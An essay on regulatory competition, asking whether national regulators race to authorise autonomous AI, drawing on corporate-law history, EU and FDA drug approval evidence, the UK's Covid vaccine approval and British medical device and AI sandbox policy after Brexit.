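# Do national regulators race to be first to authorise autonomous AI?

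## What a race between regulators is and how to recognise one

A firm usually needs authorisation, meaning legal permission to sell or use a product, before it can sell a new drug, heart monitor or car. Each country or bloc runs its own system, so a firm with a new product can often choose which regulator to approach first. Some governments now advertise how quickly their regulators decide. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, hosts a commission on AI in healthcare. The MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2025) of the commission's first meeting, in October 2025, record an ambition for Great Britain to be the "fastest and safest place to regulate AI" in medical devices.

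Critics of such ambitions fear that the two goals conflict. If one country approves quickly on little evidence, others may feel pressure to ask for less evidence too. Critics worry most about autonomous AI, meaning systems that make consequential decisions with no human checking them at the time. Examples include software that reports a chest X-ray as normal without a radiologist looking at it, and a driverless taxi.

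Who grants permission depends on the product. National agencies such as the MHRA and the American Food and Drug Administration decide on medicines. In the EU, notified bodies, which are usually private organisations paid by the manufacturer, certify all but the lowest-risk medical devices. The manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the device to show that it meets EU rules, and sell it across the EU. Vehicle authorities certify that car models and components meet the rules, a process called type approval, while American states decide whether driverless taxis may run on their roads. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, laws in the EU and the United States mostly place duties on developers without making them wait for permission.

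Regulators can shorten the wait for authorisation in several ways. Under reliance, one regulator uses another's approval in place of most of its own review. Mutual recognition goes further by making approval in one country count in others. In a regulatory sandbox, firms test a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes under relaxed rules. Staged authorisation starts with limited permission under close supervision and widens it as evidence from use accumulates.

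Regulatory competition means governments setting rules partly to attract firms or investment from one another. It becomes a race to the bottom when it leaves standards lower than each government would choose alone. In a race to the top, competition or the pull of a large, strict market raises standards. Firms engage in regulatory arbitrage when they choose where to locate or apply for authorisation because the rules there suit them. The legal scholar Smuha (2021) warns in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'* that "top" and "bottom" rarely have an objective meaning, since they depend on what a country values. Comparing standards with what each government would choose alone partly avoids this problem. By that measure, a country that tolerates more risk than its neighbours is not racing if it would do the same without competition.

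### Suburbs and Delaware

The theory starts with how people choose among American suburbs. *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956) argued that people reveal which local public goods they want by moving. It was a reply to economists who held that no market could determine the right amount of public goods such as policing, because rational citizens understate what they want in the hope of avoiding the tax. In Tiebout's account, a family with children picks a town that spends heavily on schools, while someone else picks one with a municipal golf course. With enough towns to choose from, each household can come close to the package it prefers.

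The argument needs seven assumptions. Households move freely, know what every town taxes and provides, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends, so they needn't live near a job. No town's services help or harm its neighbours. Each package of services has a best size of population, and towns below that size try to attract residents while those above it try to lose them. Tiebout himself relaxed the assumption about neighbours. A town benefits when its neighbour sprays elms against disease and suffers when its neighbour polices badly, and where such effects are large he saw a case for some form of integration. Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, later showed that the argument can be made rigorous only by treating public goods as essentially private, and that more general versions may have no stable outcome, or an inefficient one.

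In Tiebout's model, each town's budget is more or less set, and residents sort themselves among the towns. The towns do not react to each other. People can therefore move between governments because of their rules even when no government is racing.

The argument about regulatory races in the strict sense comes from company law. An American firm may incorporate in any state, wherever its offices are, and pays that state a fee. The state's law then governs relations between the firm's managers and shareholders. The law professor William Cary counted 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange as incorporated in Delaware in January 1973, and Romano (2014), in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*, puts the fees at an average of 17% of Delaware's tax revenue between 1966 and 2000. Cary argued in 1974 that because managers pick the state, states please managers at the shareholders'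 expense, in a "race for the bottom".

Ralph Winter answered in 1977 that a firm under bad law would pay more for capital and see its share price fall, until it failed or a rival bought it and sacked the managers. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore choose law that investors like. Both men assumed that states compete for firms, but Winter drew the opposite conclusion about where that competition leads (Ahdieh 2012).

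Romano sides with Winter, but her account of how states behave is more useful here. She describes "defensive competition", in which states revise their laws to keep local firms from leaving, with little hope of unseating Delaware. Her best example began in 1985, when Delaware's Supreme Court held that outside directors had breached their duty by accepting a merger price without informing themselves properly. Insurance for directors was already scarce and expensive. By 1987 thirty-five states had changed their codes to reduce directors' exposure to lawsuits, and a number of them recorded their reason in the legislative record, which was to deter local firms from reincorporating in Delaware. Romano also takes it as a sign of competition that new provisions spread among states along an S-shaped curve, as new technologies spread among firms. That seems to me weaker evidence than a stated motive,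 because states that merely copied a good idea would produce much the same curve.

Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, separates questions that this literature tends to conflate. Whether firms choose good or bad law matters wherever laws differ, even if no state is trying to attract firms, and is a separate question from whether states compete. He calls the evidence on the direction of the supposed race "almost necessarily inconclusive", partly because nobody seriously defends the extreme positions and the moderate ones are nearly impossible to tell apart in data. States may also not be moving towards an extreme. *The Race to the Middle* (2025) gives reasons why American states settle on middling rules: companies prefer regimes they know, compatible regimes gain from network effects, and a state with mainstream rules runs less risk of federal intervention.

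Delaware is a poor guide to safety regulation in one respect. Romano argues that company law has no significant spillovers because managers and shareholders bear its costs, but a badly tested device or car injures people who never chose the regulator, some of whom live abroad. She also warns in her chapter that governments do too much of whatever lets them shift the burden to non-residents.

### The pull of strict markets

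The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite tendency in *Trading Up* (1995). California had a huge car market and set emission limits to keep its air clean. Manufacturers had to meet those limits to sell there, and building every car to one standard could be cheaper than building to two. Vogel called the result the California effect. His account became something like the majority view in the study of globalisation. According to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, virtually all scholars who had examined the idea of a general race to the bottom disputed it, though the book's essays found continuing divergence between countries as well as movement towards stricter rules.

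The best evidence comes from cars. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, studied the adoption of emission standards in 129 countries over twenty years and found what looks like a race to the top, among poor countries as well as rich ones. She attributes it to countries trying to stay competitive in export markets. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* likewise links stricter standards in developing countries to their exports of cars and parts to stricter markets. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at American states' total spending on pollution abatement from 1977 to 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. These results are compatible because a car must meet the rules where it is sold, while a steel mill's pollution is released where the steel is made.

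*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) extended the argument to the EU, and *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) lists what a jurisdiction needs if its rules are to govern firms elsewhere. It must have a large market, the institutions to regulate it, and a preference for strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot leave, such as consumers, since capital will go elsewhere. And firms must find it impossible or uneconomic to keep different standards for different markets. Where these conditions hold, firms follow the EU rule worldwide although no other government has changed its law, which is the "de facto" effect. Exporters may then lobby their own governments to impose the same rule on rivals who sell only at home, which produces a "de jure" effect.

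Software often fails the condition about separate standards, because a carmaker can switch on hands-free driving in one country and leave it off in another, and a model developer can hold back a release from one region. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in an article on the political economy of AI rules, note that Apple moved to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them, but that Apple and Meta have delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty.

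### Competition over AI rules

Smuha draws from the literature five conditions for competition between regulators to produce the best rules. Governments must be able to decide separately, information about how well each regime works must be freely available, governments must be able to change course quickly, firms and people must be able to switch jurisdictions cheaply, and one country's rules must not do significant damage elsewhere. She doubts that AI meets all of them. States do decide separately, since no international body had taken over that power when she wrote. But the regimes are hard to compare without a team of specialist lawyers, the EU changes direction slowly because it has 27 member states, and talent, factories and energy-hungry computing infrastructure are expensive to move.

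Her argument about damage in other countries is subtler. A country that leaves AI unregulated will normally feel the consequences itself, so it has a reason to protect its own citizens. That reason disappears when the system is built only for export, as with tools for meddling in foreign elections, or when the government does not consider the consequence harmful, as may happen with privacy. A government may also overlook harms that take years to appear.

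Smuha nonetheless found in 2021 that the feared race to the bottom had not fully happened. Customers wanted AI they could trust, and governments saw an advantage in regulating early. If country A adopts requirements, its own firms learn to meet them, and so must firms in country B that export to A. Those exporters then press B to adopt the same rules, and B ends up doing so.

Lancieri and colleagues, writing after the US government withdrew several AI safety measures in January 2025, are more pessimistic. They model regulation as a sequential game. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade the rules. If they evade, the government either enforces harder or tolerates the evasion, and companies may finally leave the market. A country can therefore end up with no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or companies leaving.

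When many countries play at once, the model again allows four outcomes:

- separate regimes that live with some arbitrage
- harmonisation by agreement
- one strict market setting the rule for all, as in the Brussels effect
- fragmentation into incompatible national systems

Their forecast is "strategic fragmentation", with countries insisting on independence where it matters most to them and cooperating selectively elsewhere. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes the underlying choice as one between risking arbitrage and risking fragmentation, which may push like-minded countries into clubs. The model is stylised and doesn't estimate the size of the costs involved, so it is more useful for identifying possible moves than for predicting outcomes. It adds moves that the Delaware debate left out, above all evasion and exit.

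### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show when a government gains by relaxing its rules. Two equal countries share firms worth 10 in total. Under equal rules, they get 5 each. If one has laxer rules, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each lax regime causes harm of 12. A share *s* of that harm, called the home share of harm, falls on the country that allowed it, and the rest falls on the other country.

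If a country relaxes its rules while the other stays strict, its payoff changes from 5 to 8 − 12*s*, so it gains if *s* is below 0.25. The threshold is the same if the other country has already relaxed, because relaxing too brings in 3 more from firms (5 instead of 2) and adds the same 12*s* of harm at home. The payoffs to one country are as follows.

| | Both strict | Lax, other strict | Strict, other lax | Both lax |
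|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 1 | 5 | −4 | 2 | −7 |
| *s* = 0.1 | 5 | 6.8 | −8.8 | −7 |

Whatever the other does, each country does better to stay strict if all the harm from its lax rules stays at home, but does better to relax them if only a tenth of the harm does. In the second case both relax and end up with −7 each, when they could have had 5 each by staying strict. This can happen even if neither government is careless or corrupt.

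Now suppose, as in the mechanism Vogel and Bradford describe, that a large third market refuses products from lax regimes, and that losing access to it lowers a lax country's payoff by *m*. A country then gains from being lax only if 3 > 12*s* + *m*. At *s* = 0.1 the harm at home is 1.2, so any *m* above 1.8 keeps both countries strict.

The condition gives a rough way to sort products. Crashes involving driverless taxis happen in the place that authorised them, so *s* is close to 1. When a small country's approval is valid across an entire bloc, the country bears only a small part of the harm and its firms lose no access to the bloc, so mutual recognition can lower both *s* and *m*. The home share is also low for most countries when anyone can use an AI model over the internet.

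The example leaves out the benefits lost under strict rules. A slow or demanding regulator delays treatments that work and cars that crash less often. If each country lost benefits worth more than 12 under strict rules, lowering standards would leave both better off.

### Telling a race from a coincidence

A country may approve a product first without racing anyone, because the manufacturer is based and applied there, because its agency has more reviewers, or because its hospitals are short of doctors and want the product more. Two countries may also rewrite their rules in the same year because the same technology reached both, and a government may hurry to be first with strict rules, as in Smuha's account. An approval date is therefore weak evidence of a race, and so is a minister's promise to be the fastest. Four tests are more useful: whether regulators respond to each other, whether they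 compete on speed or on standards, whether firms move in response, and what happens to safety.

A regulator is probably responding to a rival if its officials give the rival's approval as their reason, or if it changes a rule soon after the rival did and nothing at home explains the timing. The liability laws of the 1980s clearly meet this test, because legislators recorded their motive. The de facto Brussels effect does not meet it. Bradford stresses that the effect often involves no race, since the EU legislates for its own market and firms elsewhere adjust while their governments do nothing.

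A regulator's speed is the time it takes from application to decision, and its standards are the evidence it demands and the conditions it attaches. An agency that hires more reviewers can shorten the queue while asking for the same evidence. In the worked example, that would attract firms without adding to the harm of 12, and rivals who copied it would benefit their own patients. But if an agency shortens its deadline without adding staff, reviewers may check less even though the written standard stays the same. Comparing the evidence behind approvals before and after a change is therefore a better way to tell whether standards have fallen than comparing the wording of the rules.

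Firms can move in more than one sense. An American company can change its state of incorporation through a vote and a merger with its own subsidiary, and Kahan cites a count of 607 such changes between 1995 and 2013. Moving a factory costs far more. But a firm that wants authorisation can often apply abroad without moving its staff, so applications and launches matter as much as relocations. A race can also happen without any firm leaving. Romano argues that the possibility of competition from other states keeps Delaware attentive, and a government can cut standards because it fears departures that would never have happened. Bradford notes that the predicted move of businesses to countries with lax pollution rules did not happen on a large scale.

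Safety is the hardest to judge. Accidents may fall after a rule is relaxed because the products improved, and they might have fallen further under the old rule. Some harms take years to appear. Recalls and incident reports help, but they depend on how thoroughly a country looks for problems, and a regulator that collects more reports can appear to have more dangerous products. The most useful comparison is between countries that authorised the same product years apart, because it shows which benefits patients or passengers in the slower country missed and which harms they avoided.

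## Medicines regulators in Europe competing for drug approvals

Since 1995, drug companies in the EU have often been able to choose which national agency reviews a medicine first, which makes medicines the closest precedent for a race to authorise AI. European governments had introduced or tightened their drug laws after thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of birth deformities. From 1965 those laws followed a common pattern, but governments still refused to accept one another's decisions automatically.

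In 1993 they settled on a compromise. The most innovative drugs would go through a centralised procedure run by a new agency, now called the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and one decision would cover the whole EU. A drug meant for a single country could usually still go to that country's agency. Most drugs meant for several countries went through mutual recognition, which soon became the busier European route. Between 1995 and 2003 there were 2,883 applications for mutual recognition and 409 for the centralised procedure (Feick 2005, *Learning and interest accommodation in policy and institutional change*).

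### How a firm chose its agency

The firm first picked a "reference member state", whose agency assessed the drug in full and authorised it. The firm then applied in any other countries it chose, and their agencies could accept the decision or object that it raised a serious public health concern. If one objected, the agencies met to settle the difference. If they couldn't agree, EU bodies were to impose a binding decision.

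Firms almost always avoided arbitration. According to Feick's *Marketing Authorization for Pharmaceuticals*, only 10 of 1,676 applications went to arbitration between 1995 and 2001. Arbitration took time and could damage relations with an agency the firm would need again, so firms withdrew the application from the objecting country and sold the drug in the others. They withdrew from at least one country in nearly half of all procedures completed until 1998, and in about 30% in 2000.

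Feick describes national agencies competing to be the reference agency, which earned fees for its work. Abraham (2002) argued in *Making regulation responsive to commercial interests* that these agencies had come to depend on industry fees for their survival. The BMJ reported in 2022 that fees had risen from 75% of the EMA's budget in 2010 to 89%. A committee of British MPs worried in 2005 that the MHRA might lose sight of public health "as it seeks to win fee income from the companies". John Griffin, who had run the British government's Medicines Division and then the drug industry's trade association, wrote in a 2002 article quoted by Feick that he had no doubt companies "shop around the various regulatory agencies" before deciding where to apply.

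### What competition did to reviews

Review times in most of the countries Feick examined converged between 1990 and 1995, which he attributes to emerging competition. Germany, which had been slow, put more staff and money into reviews involving other countries than into purely national ones, which took about 70% longer. Britain was already fast and advertised its speed. France had been extremely fast, but its average review grew longer. Feick suggests that the French were trying to gain credibility. If so, an agency can also compete by appearing more careful. Firms had some reason to value this, since other countries were more likely to challenge a hasty assessment.

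*Harmonising and competing for medicines regulation* (Abraham and Lewis, 1999) draws on 42 interviews with regulators, industry scientists and managers in Brussels, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and Britain. At least half of the regulators thought that harmonised safety standards and competition to approve drugs faster threatened public health, and Swedish regulators were the most worried. Most of the industry interviewees expected no harm. Both groups had a stake in the answer, because the European procedures reduced national regulators' independence and gave firms quicker access to markets. Abraham and Lewis could not determine which group was right because the agencies conducted the procedures in secret.

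The procedure did include a check on hasty approvals. Agencies that had lost the contest to be the reference state had no special reason to hurry, and Feick notes that they might even try to show that the winner had worked quickly but not well enough. They also had to read the file closely to find grounds for an objection. In a sample of procedures from 2000, French objections accounted for almost half of the withdrawals. But many disputes concerned the wording of the official product description, often for generic copies of old drugs, so the number of withdrawals doesn't measure how many dangerous drugs were stopped. An objection also protected only the country that made it, because the drug stayed on sale elsewhere.

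Feick considers it practically impossible to say precisely whether the European procedures improved public health. A 2004 reform left less room for regulators to compete. As the European Commission and Parliament read it, the reform required arbitration whenever agencies disagreed. It also made the centralised procedure compulsory for new substances against four groups of diseases.

### How long reviews take

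In a 2012 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Downing and colleagues compared review times for new drugs authorised between 2001 and 2010. The median first review took 303 days at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 352 at Health Canada and 366 at the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Of the 190 drugs that both the United States and Europe approved, the FDA approved 121 first.

In more recent comparisons by the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a research group that tracks six large agencies, the EMA took roughly fourteen months from application to approval, while the FDA and its Japanese counterpart took about a year or less. These totals include time the agencies don't control, such as the time firms take to answer their questions. In 2000, firms using the EMA's procedure took 179 days on average to do this, about 38% of the whole approval time, according to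 Feick.

Firms also decide where to apply first. Charles River Associates, a consultancy, reports that first approvals are shifting away from Europe and that China is becoming a more prominent place to get one. It also found that a substantial share of the new medicines approved in the United States between 2016 and 2025 had no EU authorisation. Germany's association of research-based drug companies commissioned the report, and its members benefit if Europe looks slow. Firms may never have applied for EU authorisation of some of these medicines, so their absence does not show that the regulator was the cause.

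### Deadlines and later safety problems

The best data on whether regulators approve worse drugs when they hurry come from the United States. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees and the FDA commits to deadlines. By 2008 it was promising to decide 90% of applications for new drugs within ten months.

In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons. This estimate was very uncertain (confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) because few drugs were withdrawn. The last-minute approvals included the painkiller Vioxx, which CTV News listed with four others. Vioxx left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

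The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, one of its officials also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter then conceded that his team had missed four or five "black box" warnings, the FDA's most serious kind, but said that the FDA's records had missed many as well. In the corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the gap shrank from almost fivefold to threefold.

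Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found the pattern again in a larger analysis that also counted safety alerts. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that this analysis contained errors and omitted obvious confounding variables. After correcting for both, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 article for the agency, so both sides had a stake in the dispute. They disagree partly about what a late approval indicates. A drug with troubling data may take up all the available time because it is hard to judge, and it would then cause more problems later even if nobody had rushed.

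A drug isn't harder to judge because Christmas is near, so calendar dates help separate the effects of rushing from those of a difficult review. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.64% of approvals in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the share an even spread would give. Approvals also surged at month-ends and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges were linked to more hospitalisations and deaths, especially those that regulators had rushed most. Officials still choose which files to finish before a holiday, so the dates are not quite random. Cohen and colleagues attribute the surges to regulators' internal targets, which can push reviewers to hurry even without competition from other countries.

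Some ways of going faster seem safer than others. In the FDA's breakthrough therapy programme, officials advise firms intensively while trials are still running. *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites a study by Chandra and colleagues in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*, which found that the programme shortened clinical development by 23% with little effect on the drugs' later safety record.

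### The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine

On 2 December 2020 the MHRA became the first regulator in the world to authorise the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine against Covid-19. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, said that Brexit had let Britain move faster than Europe. The MHRA's chief executive, June Raine, contradicted him the same day, explaining that the agency had used a provision of European law.

Britain had left the EU in January 2020, but EU medicines law still applied there until the end of the year. That law reserved approval of vaccines of this kind for the EMA, but Article 5(2) of the EU's medicines directive lets a member state temporarily allow an unauthorised product in response to the spread of a disease. Britain had written this exception into its own law as Regulation 174. Any member state could have done what Britain did, as Germany's health minister, Jens Spahn, said, but he added that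 EU countries had chosen to act together. Hungary acted alone in January 2021 and authorised Russia's Sputnik V, which the EMA had not approved.

Brexit may still have mattered politically, because a British government that intended to stay in the EU would have come under more pressure to join the common approach.

Other regulators criticised Britain's decision more than they copied it. The EMA said that its procedure, a conditional marketing authorisation, was based on more evidence and checks. Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious disease scientist, suggested that Britain had not examined the data as carefully as the FDA, and apologised the next day. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December, after a public meeting of advisers that it had scheduled before Britain acted. The EMA had planned to give its opinion by 29 December but brought the date forward to 21 December.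 It cited new data from the company, though German ministers had also been pressing it to hurry. The earlier date is the clearest sign of a response to Britain, but the new data could also explain it.

All three agencies judged the vaccine on largely the same evidence, from one large trial, but they checked it differently. The FDA reanalysed the raw data and questioned the company in public, while the MHRA had been reviewing results as they arrived since October and authorised specified batches. On the first day of British vaccinations, two health workers with a history of serious allergies had severe reactions. The next day, before the FDA and the EMA had decided, the MHRA warned people with such a history not to have the vaccine. Regulators that decided later could learn from Britain's experience before vaccinating their own patients.

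### Britain outside the European Medicines Agency

From January 2021 a company that wanted to sell a new drug in both Great Britain and the EU needed a British authorisation as well as the EU's. The MHRA lost its share of the EMA's review work and the fees that came with it, and by 2023 it had a backlog of applications.

Britain has been first to approve some prominent drugs. In November 2023 the MHRA authorised Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease and the first medicine based on CRISPR gene editing, about three weeks before the FDA and three months before the EU. But Britain has approved most drugs later than the EU. A 2024 analysis by the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, found that of the drugs the EU authorised in the year to December 2023, Britain had approved four sooner and 56 later, and eight still had no British approval in March 2024.

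Part of the delay in UK approvals arose because the MHRA relied on the EU's decisions for many new drugs during the UK's first three years outside the EU. A country that relies on another regulator in this way approves those drugs after it, and keeps its own reviewers for products that nobody else has assessed.

In 2023 the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, promised "near automatic sign-off" for medicines that trusted regulators had already approved. The resulting International Recognition Procedure opened in January 2024 and accepts decisions from the EU, the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Singapore. The MHRA aims to decide within 60 days if the foreign approval is recent and the case simple, and within 110 days otherwise, but it can still refuse. These targets don't include the time patients wait for the company to apply. Companies have less reason to hurry to apply in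 Britain than in the EU, because Britain accounts for only a few per cent of world drug sales.

### Project Orbis

Regulators can also work together to approve drugs faster. The FDA started Project Orbis in 2019 with the Australian and Canadian agencies, and Britain joined in 2021. A company with a promising cancer drug applies to several agencies at about the same time. The agencies share their assessments and discuss the data on joint calls, and each then decides under its own law.

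De Claro and colleagues at the FDA reported in *Clinical Cancer Research* that the agencies received 60 applications in the first year of Orbis, 38 of which had led to approvals. The median time to approval was 4.2 months at the FDA and 4.4 months in the partner countries. Britain used Orbis to authorise the lung cancer drug sotorasib in September 2021, four months before the EU.

Joint review removes most of the reward for being first, because the agencies finish at nearly the same time. It also makes them more likely to make the same mistakes. If the FDA accepts weak evidence, such as tumours shrinking in a small trial without proof that patients live longer, its partners may accept it too, because they work from the same file and much of the same analysis. Each agency can refuse approval, but a small one that usually follows the FDA's reasoning is unlikely to do so often.

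### Applying the four tests

European medicines agencies competed with one another for money in the 1990s, and their own regulators described this competition to outsiders. The Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine is weaker evidence of competition, because the FDA's timetable was already set and the EMA brought its meeting forward by only eight days. Under its recognition procedure, Britain responds to other regulators by using their assessments.

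Europe's national medicines agencies competed on speed. EU law had already fixed the written standards, so an agency could lower its demands to attract firms only by checking applications less thoroughly, and secrecy hid any such change from outsiders. France's slower reviews suggest that a reputation for care also mattered.

Firms switched regulators simply by sending their applications to a different agency, and their fees were enough to make agencies compete for applications. But Britain's quick procedures have not made most companies apply there first since 2021, which shows the limit of this competition.

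European evidence on safety is missing, and the American evidence is disputed. Studies of deadlines and holidays make it plausible that reviewers under time pressure approve more drugs that turn out to be harmful, but critics have a reasonable alternative explanation for the deadline result. Under mutual recognition, a smaller share of the harm from a hasty reference agency's approvals fell on its own country. The other agencies' right to object counteracted this only where they used it.

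## Britain's medical device policy after Brexit

Since Brexit, drug companies have needed a separate authorisation to sell in Great Britain, but little has changed for makers of medical devices. A company whose scanner or diagnostic software carries the CE mark can still sell it there without any British body checking it first. Governments planned to end this arrangement, postponed doing so several times, and in October 2026 decided to make it permanent. Over the same period, ministers promised that the National Health Service (NHS) would become the most AI-enabled health system in the world. Britain accepts the EU's decisions on most devices while trying to lead on AI, and the two policies may have different explanations.

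### The UKCA mark

According to Latham & Watkins' *UK MHRA Launches Consultation on Indefinite Recognition of CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026), the MHRA introduced the UKCA ("UK Conformity Assessed") mark to replace the CE mark in England, Scotland and Wales. Northern Ireland still follows EU device law. A manufacturer that wants the UKCA mark applies to an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, unless its device is in the lowest risk class. The mark is based on British regulations from 2002, which put older EU directives into national law. The EU has since replaced those directives with two stricter regulations, one for devices in general and one for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood. As a result, the CE mark now often requires a device to meet stricter rules than the UKCA mark does.

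Manufacturers had little reason to pay for both marks. A UKCA mark gave access to one medium-sized market, while a CE mark gave access to the whole EU and, for as long as the government kept accepting it, Great Britain. The government first planned to stop accepting CE marks in mid-2023, then moved the date to 2024 and later to the end of the decade. According to slides that the MHRA (2026) prepared for an international forum of device regulators, Great Britain would accept CE marks until 30 June 2028 for general devices certified under the old directives, and until 30 June 2030 for diagnostics and devices that meet the newer regulations.

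Companies that ignored the deadlines for adopting the UKCA mark turned out to be right. Most manufacturers put off the move while the MHRA was working out how to accept foreign approvals, as the agency acknowledged in a statement quoted in *MHRA proposes indefinite acceptance of CE-marked medical devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). About 90% of the devices on the market in Great Britain therefore rely on the CE mark. Enforcing the deadline would have risked shortages in hospitals. Manufacturers could see this, and each postponement made the next deadline less believable.

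On 16 February 2026, the MHRA opened a consultation on a proposal to indefinitely accept devices that meet the newer EU regulations (*Medical devices regulations*, 2026). Devices certified under the old directives would be accepted for longer, in line with the EU's timetable for retiring them. The MHRA also proposed a separate reliance route for devices that fall into a higher risk class under British rules than under EU rules. Jones Day's *The UK's MHRA Opens Public Consultation on Indefinite CE Mark Recognition* (2026) gives the aims as long-term certainty and avoiding disruption to supply.

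On 21 October 2026 the MHRA announced that it would recognise eligible CE-marked medical devices indefinitely. These devices will need no extra British review before sale, though Parliament still has to approve the legislation (EconoTimes, *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices*, 2026). The decision in effect shelves the plan to require a separate British mark by 2030 (Law, *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition*, 2026).

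The outcome looks more like the Brussels effect than a race, since Britain will accept products that meet EU rules on which it no longer votes. Britain also takes on any weaknesses in EU certification. Manufacturers choose their notified body, much as drug companies once chose a national medicines agency. If a body checked files too lightly in order to win business, British patients would share the harm, and the MHRA could usually act only once the device was on sale.

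### Approvals from Australia, Canada and the United States

In July 2025 the MHRA announced a shorter route to the British market for certain devices already approved by regulators in Australia, Canada or the United States. For AI, the kinds of American approval that Britain accepts matter more than the list of countries. The FDA clears many devices through its 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The MHRA had originally excluded software cleared this way, but Burges Salmon's *MHRA confirms international reliance routes* reports that the agency reversed the exclusion in its July 2025 response. The MHRA's *Patients to benefit as UK and US regulators forge new collaboration* confirmed in October 2025 that reliance would cover 510(k), De Novo (for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk) and Premarket Approval (for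 the riskiest devices).

That reversal is the closest British device policy has come to lowering the standard for devices before sale. The MHRA had judged a category of software unsuitable for a shortcut and then allowed it to use one, although the American test had not changed. The MHRA's conditions may make up some of the difference, since the July announcement covers only "specific software" that meets British criteria for equivalence. The law firm Hill Dickinson, in *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*, says the MHRA will also be able to impose further conditions, limits or duties after sale.

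The MHRA published draft regulations in May 2026. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, an eligible company will receive a "Certificate of International Reliance" and won't need the UKCA mark. The government also wants each device to carry a unique identifier, patients to receive a card describing their implant, and manufacturers to keep better technical files. Hill Dickinson says Great Britain would be among the first jurisdictions to write reliance on foreign device approvals expressly into its legislation.

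The timetable has slipped. In October 2025 the MHRA promised to open the reliance routes from 2027. According to DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, the government proposed to adopt the regulations in December 2026 and expected them to take effect in June 2027. Manufacturers would then have three years to adapt most devices and five to adapt diagnostics. MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide that draws on law firms' briefings, gives a later expected date, mid-2028, for the opening of the reliance route itself.

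In June 2026 the MHRA and the FDA announced a liaison programme, in which each agency creates a post for an officer from the other. *UK Looks To Modernize Medicines And Medical Device Regulation* (Boyle and Chatzidimitriadou, 2026) connects the programme to an earlier deal on drug prices. In April 2026 Britain agreed that the NHS would pay 25% more for new medicines, net of discounts, and the United States agreed not to use an investigation then in progress to impose tariffs on pharmaceutical products. The two countries also agreed to work towards mutual recognition of device approvals. This suggests that a government may accept a partner's approvals as part of a trade deal, a motive unrelated to which country approves first.

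Mutual recognition could change British incentives a good deal. At present a UKCA mark opens only the British market, so nearly all the harm from a lax review falls on British patients. If the United States accepted British approvals, companies could use a British review to enter the world's largest device market. American patients would then bear much of the harm from a lax review, while British reviewers and test sites earned the fees. Britain has made detailed plans only for accepting foreign approvals, which would not create this incentive.

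### The AI Airlock

The MHRA opened its first regulatory sandbox for medical AI, the AI Airlock, in April 2024. Device law is designed for products that stay much the same after approval, but AI software may change with every update and perform differently in different hospitals. In the Airlock, MHRA staff and outside experts work through these problems with developers, using real products as test cases.

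The pilot ran until March 2025 with four products. The agency received 51 applications for phase 2, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, and chose seven candidates, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). One was Tortus AI, whose software listens to a consultation and writes the notes. Its case raised the question of when such a tool starts to influence clinical decisions as well as document them, for example by suggesting diagnostic codes. Numan brought a conversational assistant for people trying to lose weight, to find out which features or claims make a wellness product a regulated device. NHS England, which runs England's health service, examined how to monitor a tool that summarises patients' records when they leave hospital. Another candidate, Eye2Gene, detects genetic eye disease.

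The Airlock does not authorise products for the market. If a product counts as a medical device, its developer still needs a UKCA or CE mark, and the MHRA issues neither. Some candidates, including Numan and Eye2Gene, used only simulations. Developers get advice and an early idea of what the regulator will require, while the MHRA learns what its guidance should cover. The programme therefore cannot lower a standard by itself, though it may give the chosen companies an advantage over those it rejected.

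When an AI system is consistently accurate, users tend to look at its output less critically as they grow used to it. The MHRA concluded that treating human oversight as a fixed safeguard may be inadequate. A product approved to assist doctors could thus become nearly autonomous in practice without any regulator having authorised the change.

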